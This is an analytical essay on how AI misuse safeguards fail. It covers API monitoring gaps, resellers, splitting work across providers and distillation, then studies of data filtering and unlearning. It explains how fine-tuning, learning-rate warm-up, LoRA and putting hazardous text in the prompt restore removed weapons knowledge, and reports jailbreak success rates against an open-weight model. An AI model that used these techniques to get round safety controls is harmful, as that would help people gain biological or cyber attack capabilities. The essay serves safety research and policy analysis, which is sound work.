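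Resellers cause a related problem, because one account can hide many people. Anthropic found an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them spent about an hour using Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system. The classifier did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Even a ban the next day comes too late to affect a project that takes an hour.

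A careful user can also split work among several providers so that none of them sees all of it. After it returned, the chikungunya platform used models with looser safeguards for prompts that Claude would refuse. In a fraud involving more than 20 dating apps, Claude wrote messages from invented people, a second company's model suggested replies for paid workers, and another model made the profile pictures. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service.

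Companies can piece such operations together if they share what they know, as Anthropic did when it told the other providers about the dating apps. Rao and colleagues found that such sharing is still immature. There is no central reporting body, people disagree about what counts as an AI incident, and logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent.

Privacy also limits what a provider can see on its own servers. Some business customers use zero-data-retention services, which process a prompt and its answer without storing them. A law firm or hospital may have good reasons to do so. A classifier can still score the text as it passes through, but investigators can't read it later, so much of the monitoring expected of a monitored API is missing for these customers. The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide its content, and its users still reached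 Claude through zero-retention partners after the first round of bans.

Finally, somebody may steal the weights, which removes the same controls as publishing them. Theft is less bad than publication in one respect, because a state that steals a model will probably keep it to itself. But theft could give the most capable actors everything the API was supposed to withhold. Removing hazardous knowledge from the model leaves less to steal, but a developer loses this advantage if it keeps a complete version on its servers for vetted users.

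Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without stealing the weights. Anthropic's research found that a model trained on a frontier model's answers can help people reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even when the answers contain little about those subjects. The safeguards don't carry over to the copy. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, so abilities copied from a monitored API may end up in a model anyone can download.

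Threat reports are a poor guide to how often monitoring works, because companies can only describe the misuse they detected, and they choose which cases to publish. Only one case in Anthropic's report covering December 2025 to August 2026, a distillation campaign, involved its Fable or Mythos models. The stronger safeguards on those models may have kept misusers away. Misusers may also have found cheaper models good enough, or Anthropic may have missed the ones who were better at hiding.

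### What remains once the weights are public

The developer of an open-weight model can't see how people use it, but other companies can see some of what happens to it. Many users lack the hardware to run a large model and rent access from a hosting service, and model hubs such as Hugging Face and ModelScope can see who uploads a model. Tse and colleagues describe these platforms and services as the main remaining places to check identities and monitor use.

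Neither model hubs nor hosting services provide a view of misuse comparable to the one OpenAI had of the Russian operators. A hub can record a download but not the prompts that follow it. Hosting services can see prompts, but a misuser can choose one that doesn't monitor them. An open-weight model's licence may forbid certain uses, but Tse and colleagues note that these restrictions often disappear when people modify a model and upload the new version.

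Another suggestion is that open-weight developers watch for misuse indirectly, for instance by studying abuse of similar hosted models. Anthropic's account of how attackers organise teams of agents could help an open-weight developer guess what people are doing with its own model. The developer then depends on companies that keep logs. This approach can reveal a type of misuse, but it won't identify the person responsible or warn a victim in time.

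Provenance marks may help investigators after a model has been misused. A developer can hide a pattern in the weights that lets someone examining a copy tell which model it came from. Other methods infer from a model's weights which earlier model it was derived from, or put an invisible watermark in the text or pictures it produces. The UK AI Security Institute compares tracing models to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, which can be useful even though a careful offender can defeat it. But these marks identify only the model, which thousands of people may be running, so they can show that a forged document came from a particular open-weight model without showing who wrote it. Users can also remove watermarks by fine-tuning the model or editing its weights.

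A developer can still publish a repaired version, and many users will install it. A hospital whose open-weight assistant starts to flatter patients would want the repair, so an open-weight release can recover fairly well from a fault like GPT-4o's, provided the hospital hears about it. Someone who values the fault will keep the old copy. The UK AI Security Institute suggests replacing a harmful model with a safer version so that the old one becomes obsolete sooner. This works best if the new version is better at everything people want. A misuser may not switch to a version that lacks the dangerous ability they were after, even if it is better in other ways.

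Tse and colleagues say that when a published model turns out to be too dangerous, the response has to come from the rest of society. For biological risks, DNA synthesis companies could screen orders. Such measures can work against people who misuse any model, including a stolen one, but they take time to set up, and the model's developer doesn't control them.

### Irreversibility as a lost option

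Suppose a model has a useful life of 24 months before better ones replace it, and it contains a hidden fault that does the same amount of harm every month. Somebody finds the fault after three months. If the model is behind an API, the provider repairs or withdraws it, so the fault does three months of harm. If the weights are public, the developer can repair new copies, but the people who exploit the fault keep their old ones. The fault then does 24 months of harm, eight times as much.

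In this case, the ability to withdraw the model was worth 21 months of avoided harm. Economists would call this ability an option, because it lets the provider decide later, when it knows more. Its value before release depends on how likely the provider is to need it. If one model in ten has such a fault, the option avoids an average of 2.1 months of harm per release.

The option to switch the model off is also worth less if the provider is slow to notice the fault. With a delay of 15 months, the longest delay in the Iranian campaign, the API in the example would prevent nine months of harm instead of 21. If the provider never finds the fault, or finds it but keeps the model running because it earns money, the option prevents no harm. An API with poor monitoring therefore loses much of its advantage over an open release.

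Publishing the weights is the only decision that can't be reversed, so the order of decisions also matters. If the developer in the example keeps the model behind an API for three months, repairs any fault that appears and then publishes the weights, it gives up three months of the extra benefits of openness and avoids, on average, 2.1 months of harm. Waiting is worthwhile if a month of harm from the fault is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a month of openness is good. The developer should therefore publish at once if the fault would merely annoy people, but if it could help somebody start an epidemic, even a much smaller chance of a fault would justify the delay.

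In practice, the harm from an open-weight release varies from month to month. It may grow as people build better tools around the model, making an old fault more dangerous. The harm that the release adds may also shrink quickly if somebody else publishes an equally dangerous model, since misusers then have an alternative. Outside researchers may find a fault sooner when they can examine the weights, which would give hosting services and DNA companies more time to prepare.

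The waiting strategy has a more serious weakness if the developer is relying on knowledge removal. Somebody might be able to restore the knowledge by retraining the model, and offering the model through an ordinary API for three months would not reveal this, because API customers can't freely change the weights. The developer would have to give the weights to trusted testers and let them try to restore the knowledge before anyone else can.

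## Removing knowledge by filtering and unlearning

In tests, a short run of fine-tuning often restores knowledge that the developer suppressed after the model had learned it. If the developer instead filtered the material out of the training data, an attacker needs more text and computing because they have to teach it to the model from the start.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough public test of filtering hazardous material out of the training data. The researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models. They studied biology related to biological weapons, using proxy knowledge, which is close to the dangerous facts but fairly harmless in itself.

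### From a keyword list to a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 scientific papers from an existing collection on biological threats. They used a language model to extract a blocklist of about 6,000 terms typical of the subject. They then searched all of the training data, more than 400 million documents, and kept any document with fewer than two of these terms. This plain text search takes little compute, and it cleared 91.58% of the documents for the main training run.

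Documents with two or more keywords could go on to a classifier, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled examples to separate papers on biological threats from general biology and everything else. The classifier might clear a news story that the keyword search had flagged for naming two viruses. Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training the main model.

The team compared two filters. The strong filter removed every document the keyword blocklist caught, without using the classifier. This was 8.42% of documents in the main run and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with more scientific and instructional text. The weak filter did the same in the main run, but in the final stage it removed only the documents the classifier also flagged, which were 4.96% of the total. The classifier therefore let through nearly half of what the blocklist had caught in that stage,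 which suggests that the blocklist alone removes a lot of harmless text.

They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models differed only in their training data, so any difference in their knowledge came from the filtering.

To measure that knowledge, the team used WMDP-Bio (WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public test of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions written by experts. One question asks which viral vector (a virus used to carry genes into cells) works in both dividing and non-dividing cells, something a gene therapist also needs to know.

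A model can score well on the test without the knowledge it is meant to measure. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, and the researchers trained their unfiltered model only until it passed 50%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a "cloze" version with 1,076 questions, which never shows the model the options together. Instead, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer and counted the most probable one as its choice.

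The filtered models scored about as well as chance on the cloze questions. Filtering also lowered the multiple-choice scores, but less than the best unlearning methods did. Scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading hardly changed. However, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that the strong filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects.

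These results probably somewhat overstate how well filtering works, because the blocklist came from the same kind of papers as the test questions. A developer who wants to remove real weapons knowledge has no such matching set and has to guess which documents matter.

### Ten thousand steps of hostile fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on the biological-threat papers for about 10,000 steps. Each step updated the weights once, using 16 passages. The attack used 305 million tokens, counting each paper twice. They ran it four times, twice on all the weights and twice with LoRA.

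All the models improved on the test, but the filtered ones ended with noticeably lower scores than the unfiltered model had before the attack. The models protected by unlearning returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues put filtering's advantage over unlearning at more than a factor of ten. EleutherAI calls the filtered models' resistance to the attack tamper resistance rather than robustness, because it doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data.

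The gap between filtered and unlearned models was clearest after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text with no hazardous material. The filtered models learned nothing about biological threats from it, but the unlearned models quickly regained much of the knowledge they had supposedly lost. A hospital that fine-tuned an unlearned model on its own records could remove the safeguard by accident.

An attack of 10,000 steps is still small. It took about 17 hours on two processors, which might cost around $100 to rent, and used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

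They expect the shortage of good text to be the greater obstacle. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they think a comparable collection could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and take much expert time. Dangerous material should be harder to collect than the proxy material in WMDP. This would stop many individuals, but a state laboratory may already have the documents. The documents that the filter removes are also easier to find than this suggests, because the training text came mostly from the public web. An attacker could run a similar keyword search and keep what a developer throws away.

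The team also tried to strengthen filtering by teaching the filtered models falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biological-threat papers to include errors, then mixed the rewritten papers into the final stage of training. At best, this slightly slowed later attacks. It often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because text about biology helped them guess.

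### Hazardous text in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biological-threat papers and asked the models each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but when given it, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model.

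This matters because many people now use models as agents that search the web and put what they find into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model may add little in such cases, since a person could use the same search tool. Their point is fair when one abstract contains the answer, though it is less reassuring when a person can find twenty papers but can't understand them.

Circuit breaking, an unlearning method, worked better here. Models with this protection mostly failed the questions even when given the answer, because the method disrupts the model's processing of the whole subject. Combining circuit breaking with filtering also improved resistance to some other attacks. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers fine-tuned a model and then supplied the abstract.

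Fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking, and the filtered model can then use hazardous text supplied in a prompt as it would any other text. With an open-weight model, the same person can do both steps, whereas a provider with a monitored API can try to block either one.

The same weakness could be useful to such a provider. O'Brien and colleagues suggest hosting a filtered model and connecting it to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. A trusted vaccine researcher would then get informed answers, while other users would get only what the filtered model knows.

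### Anthropic's smaller effect

In the same month, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) described a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. The experiment covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. They tried six ways of recognising harmful documents, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to apply written rules.

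Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best at identifying harmful documents in an artificial test set, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and a perfect score is 1.) It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so Chen and colleagues used a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94.

Chen and colleagues also tried using the larger model to check what the smaller one had flagged. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer therefore can't judge a filter by its classifier's test score alone, and has to train a model on the filtered data to find out what the filter does.

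For the main comparison, Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples. At the chosen threshold, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each). Random guessing gives 25%, so the lead over chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% reduction Anthropic reports. Tests of prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge and ordinary chemistry and biology showed no significant loss.

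Two thirds of the measured knowledge survived, a much worse result than the near-chance scores O'Brien and colleagues reported. The difference is probably because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred towards removing too much, while Chen and colleagues picked a threshold that preserved harmless abilities. Anthropic's unfiltered model also had little of this knowledge to begin with, so the experiment is only a rough guide to how the same filter would affect a stronger model. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the removed knowledge, and left that to future work.

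### Filtering single words

Both teams removed whole documents. This discards harmless text when only one paragraph of a long article is hazardous, and it misses hazardous sentences in articles about something else. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping the rest of biology.

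They trained a small classifier to mark medical tokens in context, because a word like "virus" can refer to a pathogen or to malware. In one version, called loss masking, the model could read the marked tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced the tokens, so the model never saw them. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the model's ability in biology less than document filtering did.

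The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. After token removal, it scored near chance on two medical exams, and its free-form answers to common health questions were correct about a tenth as often. Rathi and Radford also calculated that an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's computation to predict medical text equally badly, compared with 1/30 for document filtering.

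The factor of 7,000 probably depends on extending the trend below the smallest model trained, which had 61 million parameters. Computation in a series of models like this one grows roughly with the square of model size, so the largest model used only about 900 times as much as the smallest. The advantage over document filtering is large enough to remain even if the estimate is considerably wrong.

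### Why unlearning tends to hide knowledge

A developer who doesn't want to retrain a finished model from scratch can use unlearning, which takes much less compute. The developer collects a "forget set" of hazardous text and a "retain set" of ordinary text, then adjusts the weights so that the model does badly on the forget set and as well as before on the retain set.

The methods differ in what they adjust. Gradient ascent reverses normal training to make hazardous text less probable. RMU, a common benchmark method, pushes the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) towards a random pattern when the text is hazardous. Circuit breaking trains small add-ons at several layers to turn these activations away from their original direction, so that the model can't use them.

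All of these methods can produce a model that fails a test on hazardous knowledge. But a model can fail because it lacks the facts or because something stops it from using them, and the training rewards either outcome. Training mostly blocks the use of facts instead of erasing every trace of them, because blocking usually takes a smaller change to the weights, and fine-tuning can then undo the block.

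Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues tried to prevent this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Their method, TAR, starts with ordinary unlearning. It then simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model on hazardous text, and adjusts the original weights to make the simulated attack less effective. They reported that the resulting model withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and most of 28 test attacks.

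Retesting soon contradicted the claim. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of the original attacks on the published model, running each five times with the training examples in a different random order. The model initially scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio, which is chance level. For each attack, the best run raised the score above 60%, close to its level before unlearning. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely.

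Qi and colleagues also worked out why TAR had seemed to resist attacks. In the first few steps of an attack, the updates to the weights became so large that they ruined the model. An attacker can avoid this by starting with very small updates and increasing them gradually, a routine technique called warm-up. When the researchers used 100 steps of warm-up instead of 30 and then gradually shrank the updates, the attack worked every time.

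LoRA, one of the most common ways to fine-tune a model, also defeated TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues had already found this, but only two of their 28 attacks used LoRA, so the average result still looked good. The average is the wrong measure for a safeguard on public weights, because an attacker will use whatever works.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on its own retain set, the non-hazardous text it was supposed to remember, and its score on the weapons questions largely recovered. RepNoise, a similar safeguard meant to remove a model's ability to answer harmful questions, failed after training on 100 harmless examples. Harmless text could not have restored the hazardous information, so it must still have been in the models.

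The knowledge in an early version of the TAR model was poorly hidden. The model's score rose from 25% to above 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in its usual chat format and had people or another model read the full answers. A later version fixed this but often produced nonsense when asked questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model.

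By 2025, researchers could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. Filtering looks far better, but how much better is uncertain. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. Undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, an unlearning method. Document filtering, which O'Brien and colleagues used, took only 1.5 times as many as RMU.

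This may be because medicine is a broad subject and a document filter leaves a lot of it in the training data. The two studies also differed in the unlearning methods they compared with filtering and in how they measured recovery. Still, a developer who filters whole documents shouldn't count on a tenfold advantage over unlearning in every subject.

### Gradient sealing and other methods from 2026

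*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that an attacker cares less about what a released model can do than about what it can quickly learn. Fine-tuning uses gradients, which show how to change each weight to reduce the model's error on the training text. A model that answers every hazardous question wrongly may still have large gradients on hazardous text, and it will then learn that text quickly.

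They express this as a limit on what an attacker gains from one step:

gain ≤ η × L × ‖g‖ + a remainder of order η²

Here η is the step size, and L limits how quickly the forbidden ability can change as the weights move. The vector g is the part of the attacker's gradient that lies in directions that affect that ability, and ‖g‖ is its length. Ordinary unlearning lowers the starting score but doesn't specifically reduce ‖g‖, which gradient sealing is meant to do.

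It does so through the model's gates, small units that control how much of a signal passes through. In many current models, a gate with input u outputs u / (1 + e^−u). The slope of this function is 0.5 when u is zero but only about −0.002 when u is −8. The gradient through the gate is proportional to this slope, so training hardly changes a gate whose input is very negative.

Li and colleagues first fine-tune a throwaway copy of the model on hazardous text and note which gates become more active. They then train the original model so that those gates receive strongly negative inputs on such text. The training also suppresses hazardous answers and preserves ordinary ones.

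In most of their tests the method was the best or second best of nine defences, but the gains were often small. On WMDP-Bio, a sealed model with 7 billion parameters scored 34.1% after 125 steps of attack, compared with 65.4% for a model with no defence. Plain RMU did almost as well, at 34.8%. The other eight methods all kept the score below 40%, including some that other researchers had broken easily, so the attack was probably too mild to separate good defences from bad ones. It ran for at most 150 steps, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had run theirs for 10,000 steps at five times the learning rate.

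Li and colleagues also tested whether sealing slows an attacker who teaches a model facts it never learned, which is closer to what a filtered release would need. They used facts about invented authors. When the attacker and the defender had different facts about the same authors, sealing helped several smaller models but not the largest, Qwen3.5-9B, which produced 92.9% of the forbidden answers by one measure, compared with 90.9% with no defence. The figure fell to 45.1% when the defender had the attacker's exact data, but a developer can't expect to know that data in advance.

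One reason may be that the seal is only partial. In a 2-billion-parameter model, the average slope of the chosen gates fell by only about 24% on hazardous text. The attacks were also limited to standard fine-tuning, and nobody deliberately tried to reopen the gates. The history of TAR suggests that an attacker who understood the method would do better.

Other recent work leaves the stored knowledge in place. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) keeps the original weights unchanged and adds a small module that detects when the model is processing a forbidden subject and switches off selected neurons. This could suit a hosted model, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the module, just as they can leave out a guard classifier.

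Testing has improved somewhat since 2024. *TamperTest*, a framework presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, measures a model throughout a fine-tuning attack instead of only before and after. This would distinguish a safeguard that fails at step 20 from one that fails at step 9,000. It can't show what would happen under an attack the testers did not run.

### Knowledge in a detachable part

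A developer that publishes a filtered model and hosts an unfiltered one for vetted users has to train two large models, at about twice the cost of one. A newer approach trains a single model and confines the hazardous knowledge to a part that the developer can remove.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a module to a model for each sensitive subject before training begins. During training, a technique called gradient routing uses hazardous text to update the module for its subject while leaving most of the model unchanged. Removing the virology module afterwards should leave a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on virology.

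The tests covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. With four modules, a provider could in principle offer 16 combinations from one training run. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module gave results close to those of filtering the training data. Larger models lost more of the removed ability, while the loss in other abilities stayed small.

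Roland and colleagues intend their design for access control, so that a hospital and an anonymous customer can use different versions of one model. The same design would let a developer publish the core and keep the modules on its own servers behind a monitored API. The developer would have to delete the modules from the public file, because a switched-off module is easy to switch on again. Since the core resembles a filtered model, an attacker could presumably still fine-tune it or put hazardous text in the prompt.

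How cleanly the knowledge separates depends on the form of gradient routing used. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared several forms and found that two earlier ones did about as well as a weak data filter but used more computation. The best was selective gradient masking, which stops hazardous text from updating the weights that the developer intends to keep.

Moving knowledge into a detachable part after training is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) attempts this with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. The method adds new experts and trains the model to shift hazardous knowledge into them. In one comparison, the model still scored 64.3% on WMDP after the new experts were removed.

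A separate clean-up step then has to remove the rest, which was 30.5 to 36.6 percentage points on WMDP-Bio. That step works on weights that have already learned the material, so it raises the same doubts as any other unlearning. For a public release, a module trained in from the beginning is safer.

### The size of the models tested

Almost all of this evidence comes from models much smaller than those developers would worry about releasing. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and more than 20 times as many as the largest model with detachable modules for hazardous knowledge.

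| Study | Largest model | Target | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology related to weapons | Multiple-choice and cloze questions |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" size | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Multiple-choice questions |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Text prediction, exams, free answers |
| Qi and colleagues | 8 billion | Biology related to weapons | Mostly multiple-choice questions |
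| Li and colleagues | 9 billion (7 billion for weapons questions) | Invented authors, biology, cybersecurity | Extracted answers, multiple-choice questions |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, code | Comparison with filtered models |

Gradient routing has worked at larger scale for a different purpose. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used it on models of up to 32 billion parameters to confine unwanted behaviour that arises during fine-tuning. This is an encouraging sign that the method is technically feasible at that scale, but it provides little evidence about whether gradient routing would confine virology knowledge to one part of such a model.

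It isn't clear whether filtering works better or worse on larger models. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as models grew. They also found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning to catch up, as a share of the computation used to train them. Filtering could therefore leave a very large model further behind its unfiltered counterpart at release, yet take a smaller share of the training computation to undo.

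Multiple-choice tests add further uncertainty because they measure whether a model can recognise a fact, while somebody trying to make a weapon needs help with planning, troubleshooting and laboratory work. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to follow instructions or use tools, so they could not have given much practical help even if the hazardous knowledge had been left in.

### Why filtering works for facts and not for bad behaviour

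Developers have also tried to filter out toxic and generally harmful text, with less success. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes scoring training documents for harm, filtering out the worst and rewriting others to explain why their content was harmful. O'Brien and colleagues attacked some of the resulting models and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. A few harmful questions and answers in the prompt could also make these models respond harmfully.

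O'Brien and colleagues think the difference is between knowledge and propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways). A detailed laboratory method appears in few documents, and a model trained on none of them can't easily reconstruct it. But a model trained on ordinary language, including a few novels with unpleasant characters, needs no special information to insult or flatter a user, or to agree to a harmful request.

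Removing examples of bad behaviour from training data can backfire. Some researchers have found that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity, and so harder to train to avoid it. Removing hazardous knowledge might cause the same problem, since a model with no information about nerve agents may fail to identify a question about them as one it should refuse.

Rathi and Radford tested this with medicine and found the opposite. After token removal, their model learned to refuse health questions about twice as reliably as the unfiltered one, without refusing ordinary requests more often. They argue that the model only has to detect that the subject is unfamiliar. Toxic text uses familiar words, so it lacks that signal.

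The signal is crude. The filtered models could distinguish medicine from other subjects but had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filters out both subjects could train the model to refuse questions about both, but would find it hard to make it refuse only one. Document filtering did even worse, producing a model that refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

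## Where missing knowledge does not protect

Filtering controls what a model learns in training, but people can give it more information afterwards. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered questions almost as well as the unfiltered one when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. A model may also work out a missing fact by reasoning, do harm with a general skill such as programming, or cause a kind of harm that its developer didn't think to filter for. Controls on a hosted model can still act in many of these cases because they apply to what the model does, however it gained the ability.

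### Documents newer than the model

A security fix for the Firefox browser can become public before users receive the update, and anyone who reads the changed code can get a good idea of where the fault was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

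Filtering could not have prevented this, because programmers keep publishing new fixes after a model's training has ended. Researchers likewise keep publishing new papers on viruses. A developer can remove only the documents that exist when training starts, while an open-weight model may stay in use for years.

A provider that hosts the model can see the fix in the prompt and the attack code in the answer, so it has two chances to block the exchange. It still risks blocking a legitimate security test or missing an attack split into harmless-looking pieces.

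*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of safeguards against cyber misuse. Simple techniques got past the safeguards on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu, between 64% and 100% of the time, and never got past those on Claude models. This suggests that an unskilled attacker gets much more help from GLM-5.3 than from Claude. The tests can't show how Claude would hold up against experts, and Anthropic has an interest in the result because it competes with Zhipu.

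### O'Brien's reassessment

*Deep Ignorance* argues in a footnote that a model adds little when an attacker could use the same search tool. By autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien, the paper's lead author, no longer believed this. O'Brien attributed the mistake to thinking of models as chatbots, which mainly answer questions, whereas agents also do the work. O'Brien already knows how to program but still gets a great deal of help from Claude agents that run experiments day and night.

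Suppose a project needs ten facts and 1,000 hours of skilled work. If anyone can find the facts with a search engine, a chatbot that repeats them adds very little. An agent that does 600 hours of the work adds a lot, even if it has to look up the facts first. Filtering removes the facts from the model but leaves most of its ability to do the work.

This argument is strongest for projects done entirely on a computer. O'Brien's example is software research, where an agent can write the code, run it and read the results. An agent without a robotic laboratory can't grow a virus, and Anthropic judged that its weaker models had given mainly clerical help to the researcher who wanted to adapt bird flu to mammals. In biology, O'Brien's point therefore applies more to planning, data analysis and design than to laboratory work.

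O'Brien also thinks the 2025 paper was too optimistic, and that it should have emphasised that filtering is not enough if attackers have the weights, rather than that filtering stops a model from learning dangerous material. The paper's measurements still stand. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models become more capable.

In O'Brien's view, a lasting solution would have to stop an open-weight model from learning the dangerous subject later and from reasoning about it when someone supplies the text. Developers don't yet know how to do this, and O'Brien thinks they need new science, not just larger versions of existing methods. Circuit breaking partly worked until the researchers fine-tuned the model. Even a version that survived fine-tuning would prevent a hospital's model from helping a doctor understand a new paper on an outbreak.

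The people who replied to O'Brien mostly questioned whether the warning was needed. One had seen little sign that open-weight developers were treating filtering as a robust solution, and asked which companies were. Another thought that companies that advertise filtering tend to release weak models. O'Brien offered Kimi K3.1 Pro, a strong model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as a counterexample. The critic accepted that the model Moonshot was demonstrating mattered, but expected the company to publish less impressive weights later. A third person had become more optimistic about filtering.

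These replies are about how companies behave, so they mostly don't address the argument about agents. If few companies rely on filtering, fewer people will be misled about it, but a developer that does rely on it still has the same problem.

### Facts a model can work out for itself

An older objection is that a capable model might rediscover what its developer removed. When O'Brien presented the filtering results in 2025, one reader suggested that a model with no information about bombs might still use general physics and chemistry to answer a question about a compact device that releases a lot of energy very quickly. The reader argued that a developer could prevent this only by removing those subjects too or making the model worse at reasoning.

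The same reader granted that language models had so far been bad at this sort of invention. That was a reasonable defence of filtering in 2025, but it holds only while models stay bad at invention. *Deep Ignorance* can't settle whether filtering would protect against a more capable model, because the small models it tested would probably fail at a long chain of reasoning with or without filtering.

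Some facts are much easier to work out than others. A model that understands chemistry can calculate roughly how much energy a reaction releases, but it is much harder for it to work out which changes to a virus would help it spread between people, because the answer depends on many details of how the virus and its host have evolved. Scientists usually learn this by experiment. A model might narrow down the possibilities, but somebody would still have to test them, and each test could take weeks and be dangerous.

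Software is different because an agent can test a guess in seconds. If its attack on a program fails, it can read the error message, change the code and try again. In this way it may discover an important fact about the program that it didn't know at the start. Filtering should therefore protect better where missing facts take a lot of time or money to discover, as they do in much of biology but seldom in computer security.

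An output classifier on a hosted model has a chance to catch dangerous instructions whether they came from the model's training, its input or its reasoning, because they look much the same in each case. It may still miss an answer to an indirect question if neither the question nor the answer uses suspicious terms.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is the most prominent attempt so far to reduce a dangerous skill in a powerful open-weight model. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made it by giving Kimi K3, its July model, much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

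Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at hacking as this training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between a model's initial training and its final tuning, and to security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

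This is milder than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, because K3.1 Pro started from K3 and presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security.

Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released model with a version trained the same way but without the removal. Its in-house test uses real faults in software such as the Linux kernel, the Exim mail server and Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs. *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026) describes the procedure, in which the model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It then has to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a fault), run commands of its own choosing in an isolated copy of the system, and retrieve a hidden string as proof. It has three attempts and no strict time limit.

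The version that kept the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores of 33.3% for the older K3 and 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, a rival open model from DeepSeek. The extra training would have raised the score about 57 points above K3's, and removing the security data reduced that gain by less than 10 points.

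Even that effect may be partly luck. All four scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21: 19 for the version without the removal, 18 for DeepSeek's model, 17 for the released model and 7 for K3. If the test has only 21 tasks, the versions with and without the removal differ by just two tasks. Two equally good models, each with an 18 in 21 chance of solving each task, would differ by two or more about half the time. A test with 42 or 63 tasks would also fit the scores and make the effect somewhat more convincing. The improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro is too large to be luck at any of these test sizes.

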